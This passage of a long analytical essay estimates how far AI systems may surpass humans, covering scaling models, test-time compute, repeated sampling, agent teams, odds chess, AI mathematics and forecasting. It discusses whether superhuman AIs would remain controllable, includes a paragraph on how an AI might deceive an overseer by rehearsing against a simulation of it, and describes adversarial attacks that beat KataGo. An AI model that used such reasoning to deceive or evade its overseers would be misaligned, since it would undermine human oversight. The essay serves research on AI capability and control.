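Other evidence gives higher estimates. People with larger brains score slightly higher on IQ tests, by about 0.3 SDs for each SD of brain size. One SD of brain size is about 12% of volume, so a tenfold increase is about 20 SDs and would raise IQ by about 6 SDs if the trend continued that far. Greenblatt gives this estimate little weight because it extrapolates far beyond the data, since nobody has a brain ten times the normal size.

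The error bars are wide enough to change the conclusion. Six tenfold increases would put the AIs about 2 SDs above the best humans if each added only 0.5 SDs, as in the SAT result, and more than 10 SDs above if each added 1.9, as in the calculus exam result. Greenblatt thinks people might just barely be able to control AIs 4 SDs above the human range, given strict limits on the AIs' speed and number and a great deal of human checking. He thinks the AIs in his central case would probably be uncontrollable.

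The bell curve is also an assumption. Greenblatt's alternative uses rank, with each tenfold increase in effective compute improving an AI's rank in its profession by a factor of 20, for example from the 2,000th best engineer to the 100th. Once an AI passes first place, the ranking extends to the people on additional, imaginary Earths. An AI researcher that starts in tenth place would, after six tenfold increases, be the best across about ten million Earths. In a profession of two million people, that is about 7.4 SDs above the median. The SD model puts the same AI at about 11 SDs, where finding its human equal would take more than a billion trillion Earths.

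Redwood Research prefers standard deviations (SDs) overall, because counting ranks implies that progress above the human range is slower than it really is. For example, the best Go program that developers could build today would easily beat the best player on a billion Earths. But counting ranks may fit better near the top of the human range, because AI has usually passed through that region more slowly than the SD model predicts.

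### How long machines take to cross the human range

Bostrom suggested in his 2014 book that the gap in intelligence between a dull person and a brilliant one looks large only to other people, and that AI might cross it very quickly. The history of games doesn't generally support this. Mac Hack, a program from MIT, beat a person in a chess tournament in 1967, but the world champion didn't lose a match to a computer until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. AI Impacts, a research group that collected such histories, found that programs took decades to cross the human range in chess, draughts and Go, but only a few years in image recognition.

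The number of years machines take to cross the range of human ability is a poor measure of its width, because it also depends on how fast the inputs grow. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades. At that rate, a dollar bought about 190,000 times more computing in 1997 than in 1967. The human range in chess was therefore wide even when measured by hardware alone, and programming also improved over that period.

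A single training run can cross the range much faster. AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned only by playing itself, went from about the level of the 1,000th best human Go player to slightly above the best between hours 15 and 40 of one run. Redwood Research warns that this makes progress look too fast. The small model in that run soon levelled off, and the stronger final version needed more computation to pass the same two points. Programmers had also been working on Go for decades before the run began.

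Reasoning models gained about 2 SDs in programming contests in the seven months between OpenAI's release of o1-preview in September 2024 and o3 in April 2025. Greenblatt estimates that the gap between the median employee of an AI company and its few best researchers is about 3 SDs. At the same pace, AI would cross that gap in less than a year.

Unlike contest problems, research questions have no answer key. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, has been faster since reasoning models appeared in 2024. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes training easier, and Epoch cautions that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much. To estimate how fast AI's research taste improves, AI Futures Project used the speed at which AI had crossed the human range on other measures.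 If good taste is harder to check than good code, that estimate may be too high.

The time AI takes to cross the human range can also be used to estimate how far it will go afterwards. In an example from Redwood Research, AI takes two years to go from the level of the median researcher to that of the best few, a gap of 3 standard deviations (SDs), and then makes five years' worth of progress in one year. It would gain another 2.5 gaps, or 7.5 SDs, in that year. If the crossing had taken three years, the same five years' worth of progress would add 1.7 gaps, or 5 SDs. This method doesn't involve guessing about compute, but it works only once AI has nearly finished crossing.

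Measures that use time instead of percentiles still depend on which people are chosen. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, rates models by how long skilled humans take to do the tasks the models can complete. A forecaster at AI Futures Project notes that the people timed on the longer tasks seem to have been more skilled than those timed on the shorter ones.

### Whether one scale fits AI systems

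All these methods place an AI at one point on a line. There is some justification for doing this with people, because their scores on different cognitive tests correlate, and the general factor summarizes those correlations. An AI scale needs similar correlations among AI benchmarks.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives every model *m* a capability C and every benchmark *b* a difficulty D and a slope α, and chooses the values that best reproduce the known scores:

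expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model whose capability is two points higher should score 88%. The method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. For example, an old model and a new one can be compared through an intermediate model that shares an easy benchmark with the old model and a hard benchmark with the new one.

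The resulting scale gives distances as well as a ranking, but its zero is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, so "twice as capable" has no meaning on this scale either. The formula also assumes that capability has a single dimension. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at everything else still gets one number, which depends on how many mathematics benchmarks are in the collection.

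Studies of how language models' scores on different benchmarks correlate find a strong common factor, though not only one. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, 2024) reported that one dimension explained roughly 80% of the variation in scores across models, far more than the 40% to 50% that g explains among people. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Ryan Burnell and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling, described the results better than one. The models in both studies are long out of date.

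The 80% is less impressive given how much the models differed in size and training. If psychologists tested people aged four to twenty, scores in vocabulary, arithmetic and map reading would correlate strongly, because the older ones would do better at everything. The correlations would be much weaker among twenty-year-olds alone. A benchmark scale can therefore reliably separate a 2026 model from a 2023 one and still be a poor guide to which of two current models is better at a particular job.

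Giving people the same tests wouldn't convert a scale built from AI scores into human SDs either, because abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in an AI. Redwood Research expects that by the time AI rivals top experts across a whole profession, it may be radically superhuman at some subtasks, and therefore weaker than those experts at others. An overall figure of "6 SDs above the best human" would hide these differences.

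## Experiments that give AI systems more time, more copies or a better model

A common scale can show that one AI system is ahead of another, but not why. Researchers can find out by giving a program more time, running more copies of it or replacing it with a better program, while keeping everything else the same. The results bear on whether faster, larger and better information processing is enough to outsmart people, because machines' advantages in speed and volume are well established, but an advantage in quality needs separate evidence. The lack of that evidence would hardly matter if more time or more copies could always make up for lower quality.

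### Thinking time in chess

Under a fixed time limit, doubling a chess engine's speed has the same effect as doubling its thinking time, and Elo ratings measure that effect. A player's expected score depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. A lead of 70 points means an expected score of about 60% (counting a draw as half a win), and a lead of 300 points means about 85%.

In *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, a post on a computer-chess forum, Blass recalls that doubling an engine's speed used to add about 70 Elo points, and says that today's top engines gain almost nothing from it. A doubling can add around 300 points when an engine has almost no time to think, but only about 30 some ten doublings later. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, which draws on more than 110,000 games, also found that gains shrank as engines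 examined more positions per move. The rules of chess are probably part of the reason, because two nearly perfect players will usually draw, however long one of them thinks. Blass suspects that extra speed would be worth more in a version of chess without draws.

The same test shows how much a better program helps. Stockfish needed to examine fewer than 100,000 positions per move to beat Fruit, an older engine about as strong as a top human player. A modern PC can do that in a fraction of a second. Stockfish needed fewer than 1,000 positions per move to beat a good club player.

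How an engine uses its time also matters. *Useful data*, a page on the Stockfish project's wiki, reports how Stockfish performs when it works out several of its best moves instead of only the best one. With the same amount of time, working out five moves made it about 235 points weaker, an expected score of about 21% against the ordinary version, because it spent part of its search on moves it was not going to play.

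Psychologists have used time pressure to separate two parts of human chess skill, fast recognition of familiar patterns and slow search through moves and replies. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) studied blitz tournaments, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game. Blitz results, with less than 5% of the usual time, accounted for up to 81% of the variance in players' ratings. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) reported that Kasparov's rating was "only slightly lower" when he played about six opponents at once. The difference was about 100 points, enough to take him from first in the world to around tenth.

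In 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared grandmasters' errors in games at different speeds and in blindfold games, and argued that search matters more than Gobet and Simon had claimed. Gobet disputed their conclusion the same year in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*. *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007) then found that ratings predict results less well when players have less time, which suggests that strong players depend on slow search at least as much as weak ones do.

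These findings conflict less than the dispute suggests. In blitz both players have less time, so the better one usually still wins, though both may play worse than they would with hours to think. A correlation between blitz results and ratings therefore reflects the players' relative skill and can't measure how much the standard of play falls.

### Longer reasoning in language models

Giving a reasoning model more time lets it generate more tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 with much larger token budgets than usual (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). The models could submit answers repeatedly, and a run counted as a success if any submission was right. The researchers also compared one long run with ten short ones that had the same total budget.

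| Benchmark | Budget raised from the usual limit | Gain in points | One long run | At least one of ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million tokens | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
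| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The budgets grew by very different factors, so the gains are not directly comparable. TerminalBench's budget rose by only 37%. If its score kept rising at the same rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points, not far below the figure for FrontierMath. HealthBench's budget grew more than 600-fold with almost no gain in score. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

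Giving credit for any correct submission also inflates the models' scores. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

AI systems may also use extra tokens to refine a poor plan. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps) assigned to train other models. More tokens helped on easier benchmarks, but on a hard mathematics contest the gain from about 14 million more was one correct answer, which could be chance. The agents used the extra tokens to try more variations of their initial strategy, when they needed a different one.

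### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues built tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. One kind of question mentioned an apple and an orange, added up to five irrelevant mathematical statements, and asked how many fruits there were, to which the answer was always two. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% with long reasoning. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1 was right in 70% of its shortest answers and 30% of its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 changed less. All three models are now out of date.

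In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to study hours, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, and they found no such decline on ordinary arithmetic tests. Some of the steepest falls come from comparing a model's shorter and longer answers to the same question. A model that is failing to solve a problem will probably write more, so the failure may cause the length, not the reverse. On logic puzzles, accuracy fell consistently in these comparisons, but much less regularly when the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves.

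*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), however, describes work in which accuracy rises with the length of reasoning and then falls, because errors accumulate from step to step. With a 1% risk of an uncorrected error at each step, a hundred-step argument is more likely to be wrong than right. The best length in that work was shorter for more capable models, so a better model can reduce the time needed, just as more time can make up for a weaker model.

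*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes extra reasoning that only wastes tokens from extra reasoning that turns a right answer into a wrong one. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (October 2026) looked for both by making six models answer at many points during their reasoning. Most late steps changed nothing, and on average 41% to 74% of the reasoning was redundant, depending on the model. Accuracy at the end was 5.6 to 13.4 points below its peak, though the true loss may be smaller because a peak picked out afterwards is partly luck.

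None of this makes speed a handicap. A fast system can stop early if it can detect when it has a good answer, but more speed doesn't give it that ability.

### Repeated attempts and the coverage formula

A developer can also run a model many times on the same problem. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and it fails on all of *k* independent tries with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. So:

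coverage = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model is right on 5% of its tries (*p* = 0.05) and gets 50 tries (*k* = 50), the chance that every try fails is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Coverage, the chance that at least one try is right, is therefore about 92%.

The formula needs *p* for each particular problem rather than an average over many problems. Suppose a model solves half of a set of problems 10% of the time and never solves the other half. Its average is 5%, but fifty tries at each problem would solve just under half of the set. Bay and Yearick prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) that using the average always gives too high a figure when problems differ in difficulty.

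The error can be large. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. The formula predicts that it would solve 96% of the problems at least once in ten tries, but the measured solve rates gave 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a different model helped less than one might hope, since the two tended to fail on the same problems.

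Still, coverage can rise a lot with more tries. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave models up to 10,000 tries at each problem. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage of the same mathematics problems rose from 82.9% at 100 tries to 98.4% at 10,000. An even smaller model, Pythia-160M, rose from 0.27% with one try to 57% with 10,000. Some of that was probably lucky guessing, because many of the answers are short numbers. On programming contest problems, where a guess is unlikely to work, every Pythia model scored zero even after 10,000 tries.

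Which of two models is better can depend on the number of tries. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each try, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The second does much better with one try per problem, but with 256 tries the first solves practically all of them and the second still solves half. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that training by reward can raise a model's accuracy on a single try while shrinking the set of problems it can ever solve.

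### Recognising a right answer

Fifty candidate answers are useful only if someone can tell which one is right. Computers can test a program or check a formal proof, but they can't check the answers to most questions this way. One common substitute is voting, which picks the answer that appears most often. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. The most common answer in a thousand tries will almost certainly be the wrong one. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of answers chosen by voting or by a scoring model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

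An imperfect checker also limits success. Suppose a system makes 2,000 attempts at the problem with *p* = 0.05, so that 100 are right and 1,900 are wrong. A checker that accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones will accept 95 of each, so an answer picked at random from those will be right half the time. Iyengar derives the general formula, which shows that more attempts can't raise success above this limit. Rare successes therefore need a much stricter checker than common ones. In this example, reducing the share of wrong answers it accepts to one in 200 would raise the limit to 91%.

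*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reported in September that doubling the attempts from 8 to 16 raised coverage on its hardest problems from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the accuracy of the selected answers stayed at about 38%.

Selection can work much better than that. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano to repair real software. The model solved 67.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 79.0% in at least one of eight attempts. When AI critics and judges chose among attempts without seeing the final tests, the chosen attempts solved 76.4%.

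The method relies on repeating weak judgements. If a judge picks the better of two answers 55% of the time, the majority of 101 votes is right about 84% of the time, provided the judge's errors are independent. Often they are not independent. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics test fooled at least six of eight AI judges, and asking such judges again mostly repeats the mistake. Giving a judge more information can help more than collecting more votes. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues showed the judge more of the software that the answers were meant to repair, it recovered 40% of the possible gain from one set of attempts instead of 24%.

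Feedback from outside helps for the same reason. In the AI Security Institute's experiments, models gained 9.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam when they could resubmit answers without learning whether they were right, and 25.2 points when they did learn.

### Teams of agents

Copies can also divide a task and exchange messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google researchers and since extended, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. Some teams had a coordinator, some discussed the task as equals, some combined the two, and some worked separately until a final step joined their results. The study tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, with the same tools and roughly the same total computing.

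On average, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but the results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the success rate by 80.8%, from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, agents working separately cut the success rate by 70%, from 56.8% to 17.0%. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall, whereas a team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

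Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because the remaining room for improvement is too small to make up for the overhead of coordination. With only six benchmarks, it is hard to separate this threshold from differences between the tasks, and there are exceptions on both sides of it. A team of equals did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time. Adding a coordinator made results worse on command-line tasks, even though a single agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time. The two programming benchmarks used just 20 tasks each, so small differences on them mean little.

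In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that a single agent that makes perfect use of everything it has read can do at least as well as a team of agents that pass each other summaries, because a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the original material. In their tests on questions that require several linked facts, a single agent matched or beat five team designs given the same thinking budget, except at the smallest budget, which was too small for any system to reason properly.

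Real agents don't make perfect use of long material, so a team of agents may do better than a single one. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (October 2026) compares what a single agent loses track of as a task gets longer with what a team loses at each handoff between agents. It measures both losses on an accounting task and uses them to calculate how long the task must be before a chain of agents, each doing five steps, should outperform a single agent.

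Experiments with equal budgets test whether a team uses a fixed amount of processing better than one agent does, but not what happens when someone can add agents without cutting each one's share, as a large AI company can. Even then, coordination uses some of the processing. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (November 2026) found that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight. In larger teams, each agent used more and the total kept rising. These token counts don't show whether larger teams built better applications or built them sooner.

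### Where volume replaces quality

The most direct test compares many tries by a small model with fewer tries by a large one, using the same total amount of computing. Brown and colleagues did this with two versions of Llama 3, one nearly nine times the size of the other. The small version solved more problems in at least one try on school mathematics, harder mathematics and formal proofs. On programming contests, the large version was almost always the better use of computing.

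Several attempts by a cheaper model can also cost less than one attempt by a more expensive model. In the same study, five tries by DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 29.6% of a set of software faults for $10.80, while one try by GPT-4o fixed 24.0% for $39 and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. Those models and prices date from 2024, but the trade-off between the number of attempts and the price of each doesn't depend on them.

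McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained less than older ones from splitting a budget into ten short runs on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did better with one long run. Newer models also solved tasks that older ones failed even with very large budgets. In a simulated network attack with 32 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, stopped making progress well short of the end, although it could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, completed most of the steps.

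More attempts can therefore make up for a weaker system when it has a real chance of success on each try and there is a reliable way to identify the successes. Splitting the work among agents helps when the parts don't depend much on one another. Extra attempts or copies help little with problems the system never solves, questions without a good checker, or long chains of steps in which each depends on the last.

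Making more attempts helps an AI outsmart people when it can check privately which ones work. An AI looking for a flaw in a program can try a million inputs on its own copy, and a crash will show which one worked. An AI trying to deceive an overseer can't easily test its story beforehand, and a failed first attempt puts the overseer on guard. To practise many times, it would need a good enough simulation of the overseer, and building one depends on the quality of the AI's thinking.

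## Direct contests between AI systems and people

The meaning of an AI's victory over people depends on how much the AI could practise, which differs from contest to contest, and on who the people were, what they stood to gain and how long they had to think.

### Chess with a piece missing

The best chess programs have been far stronger than any person for years, so an even game no longer measures much. Odds chess, in which the stronger side starts without one of its pieces, is a nearly pure test of outsmarting because the machine has fewer resources and can win only by playing better.

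In March 2024, Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built around a neural network, started without a knight and lost to David Navara at fast time limits. It was the program's first match of this kind against an elite grandmaster. Its developers then trained a network specifically for playing a piece down. That December, the new version beat Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Leela Chess Zero (2024) had already reported a lopsided win over another grandmaster, Aleksandr Lenderman.

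| Date | Opponent | Leela started without | Opponent's time | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | A knight | Fast | 2 wins, 2 draws, 6 losses |
| By November 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | A knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | A knight | Fast | 6 wins, 7 draws, 1 loss |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | A rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
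| November 2025 | 17 players with an average rating of 2166 | A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | A queen (Xiong gave up a knight) | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost by 14 points to 20 |

The improvement during 2024 came mainly from better information processing. An ordinary engine assumes that its opponent will reply perfectly. In a position that is lost against perfect play, it rates every move as about equally hopeless, so it does not favour the one that a person will find hardest to answer. The new network had learned which positions people fail to win.

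Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reported that Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, also lost a knight-odds match to Leela by 14 points to 2 and was surprised to lose with an extra rook. In the discussion, one forum member said that Leela wins by playing the "trickiest" move, which works on fallible humans but probably less well on other engines. Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on his home computers, disagreed in part, arguing that a side with less material should avoid exchanges against any opponent because it is better to be behind nine to eight than five to four.

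People do much better when they have more time. In January 2025, the former US champion Joel Benjamin played eight knight-odds games against Leela, with an hour for each game plus 30 seconds a move. Benjamin's rating was 2473, about 200 points below Liang's. A message quoted in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) gives the score before the last game as four points to three in his favor, so he could no longer lose the match.

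The November 2025 match, held at a chess club in Jerusalem, offered prize money for wins and draws so that the players would take it seriously. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) calculates that without a rook, Leela performed like a player rated 2321 in these slow games. In blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, it had performed at 2909. Extra thinking time seems to be worth nearly 600 rating points to the human side. This estimate is probably a little too high, because Leela tends to perform better against stronger opponents. Against the titled players in Jerusalem it performed at 2417, which reduces the gap to about 490 points. A gap of that size still corresponds to an expected score of about 94% for the higher-rated side.

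The extra time didn't make winning easy. Nobody won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by the chess site Lichess, and some players lost with over 90%. Leela kept the positions complicated until its opponents overlooked something. The players who won simplified into endgames where their extra material decided the game. Preparation can also help. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes how its writer won with a very old opening line after noticing that Leela doesn't avoid standard openings when it is missing only a knight.

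In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat the chess engine Leela over 30 blitz games in which Leela had given up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that titled players played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds. Several grandmasters failed, and only Xiong, one of the few players sometimes called super-grandmasters, won the prize. Leela took one or two seconds over most moves.

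Skill can therefore make up for a large material disadvantage, but not an unlimited one. Kaufman's project estimates that in slow games, a player rated about 2600 with an extra knight would break even against Leela, as would one rated about 2400 with an extra rook. Both are very strong players, and an average club player would need a much bigger advantage to have an even chance.

### The weakness in KataGo

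Leela's opponents tried to beat it by playing good chess. In 2022, researchers beat a superhuman Go program without playing good Go.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an AI solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by tricking it into serious blunders. In the best-known version, the attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones and slowly surrounds it. KataGo doesn't respond until it is too late to save the stones. The same trick worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training of the attacker. Human experts could also learn it and beat the programs consistently without a computer's help.

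KataGo's developers had not designed it to withstand deliberate attacks, so *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether added defences could repair the weakness. It tried three: training KataGo on hand-built examples of the trick, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three.

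The researchers trained an attacker, taught KataGo to resist it, then trained another attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated the process. Each new version of KataGo could resist every earlier attacker. According to *Beyond the Board* (2024), the last version still lost 42% of its games against the next attacker, even at a setting where it plays far above human strength.

Go should have favoured the program over its attackers. The program normally plays far better than any person, an attacker can choose only from a small set of legal moves, and playing well does not conflict with resisting attack. Attackers have many more ways to confuse a system that reads email or browses the web.

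The conference abstract of *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* distinguishes between average-case ability and worst-case robustness, and "superhuman" can refer to either. KataGo is superhuman in the average case because it beats people who play normally. To be superhuman in the worst case, it would have to beat every strategy that people can find and carry out, and it has not done so. KataGo almost always beats a strong player who doesn't know the trick, but it usually loses to the same player a week later, after they have learned it, even though neither side has improved at ordinary Go.

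Worst-case performance matters more in a conflict, because opponents choose their strategies. But the researchers could play unlimited games against an unchanging copy of KataGo, and they used another AI to search for its weakness. People in conflict with an AI might have no such copy. The AI might also learn from its first defeat, while KataGo kept losing to the same strategy until someone retrained it. People also have weaknesses, and a company whose AI talks to millions of people has many chances to find them.

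### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics has no opponent who can set a trap. It also has no formal matches, but specialists have had a strong incentive to settle its famous problems because doing so makes a mathematician famous.

AI has recently solved many problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem. In mid-2025, the big news was that AI could match the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

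According to djbinder, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This suggests that the AI systems' success did not come mainly from testing huge numbers of possible counterexamples.

The largest batch of results came on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the problems are fully solved and that the papers settle special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, at a cost the paper estimates very roughly at $100 to $1,000. One result, which took more than the usual procedure, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros still in question lie in a vertical strip, and the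 Riemann hypothesis says that they are all on its centre line. The new proof shows that the outer eighth of the strip on each side contains none. Mathematicians had previously ruled out only a narrowing sliver.

Three hours of computing is very little compared with the decades specialists had spent on some of these problems. This is strong evidence of an advantage in quality, because more time and more people had not produced the same results. It isn't conclusive, since mathematicians might have solved many of the problems eventually, and the machine's memory of the whole literature also helped. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes one of his favourite tricks, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. He found it in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that, he wrote, "could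 not be farther apart". Someone who had read Sauer's papers could have had the same ideas, but few people know those papers and both problems.

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved only about 6% of them. That rate is extraordinary for research, where a failed attempt uses only computing time, though it would be a terrible score on an exam. Checking can also be very quick. Fortune (2026) reported that an AI resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, on a Sunday afternoon in July 2026, and that others had verified the result by the next morning. In the October release, 42% of the problems came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People had to find the errors in the rest. OpenAI withdrew three of its proofs within days and repaired fourteen others.

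Unlike a mathematical proof, a plan to outsmart people can't be certified by a computer in advance, and failed attempts put the victims on guard. A proven theorem also stays proven, as djbinder notes, but people can study a winning strategy and find a way to beat it, as they did with KataGo.

### Forecasting against the best human forecasters

To outsmart people, an AI would need to be good at predicting and persuading them. Forecasting tournaments test one kind of prediction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests, though they could turn out to be wrong on both counts.

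In forecasting, the human standard is usually a group of superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. On ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark has "market" questions, taken from prediction markets, and "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics.

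The standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened. Lower is better. A 70% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.09, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model the institute had tested, and 0.081 for superforecasters. By July 2026, the institute had found that the best AI systems had probably caught up. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* says that the results fit parity better than outperformance.

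Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. The company has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the objection is reasonable. The institute had planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Before the July results, the company's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* pointed out that superforecasters had a large lead on market questions, scoring 80.3 while the best AI scored 75.8. On that scale, perfect foresight scores 100 and always forecasting 50% scores 50.

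The market questions have a further problem, because forecasters can see the market price before they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed the 527 human and AI entrants up to 11 August and found none that reliably beat this price. The superforecasters and one AI system came closest. Anyone could have done about as well by copying the price, so a tie on market questions is weak evidence of how well either side forecasts unaided.

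Live tournaments avoid the problem of old human forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly pits a team of professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero is a tie and a negative score means the professionals were ahead.

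| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The gap in the last season was so small that two equally good teams would show one at least as large about 93% of the time. As individuals, the professionals still did better, with four of the ten finishing ahead of every bot. But they held only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

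A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, far worse than the team of ten. Averaging more forecasts helps when the forecasters are about equally good and make different mistakes, but here it mostly diluted good forecasts with bad ones.

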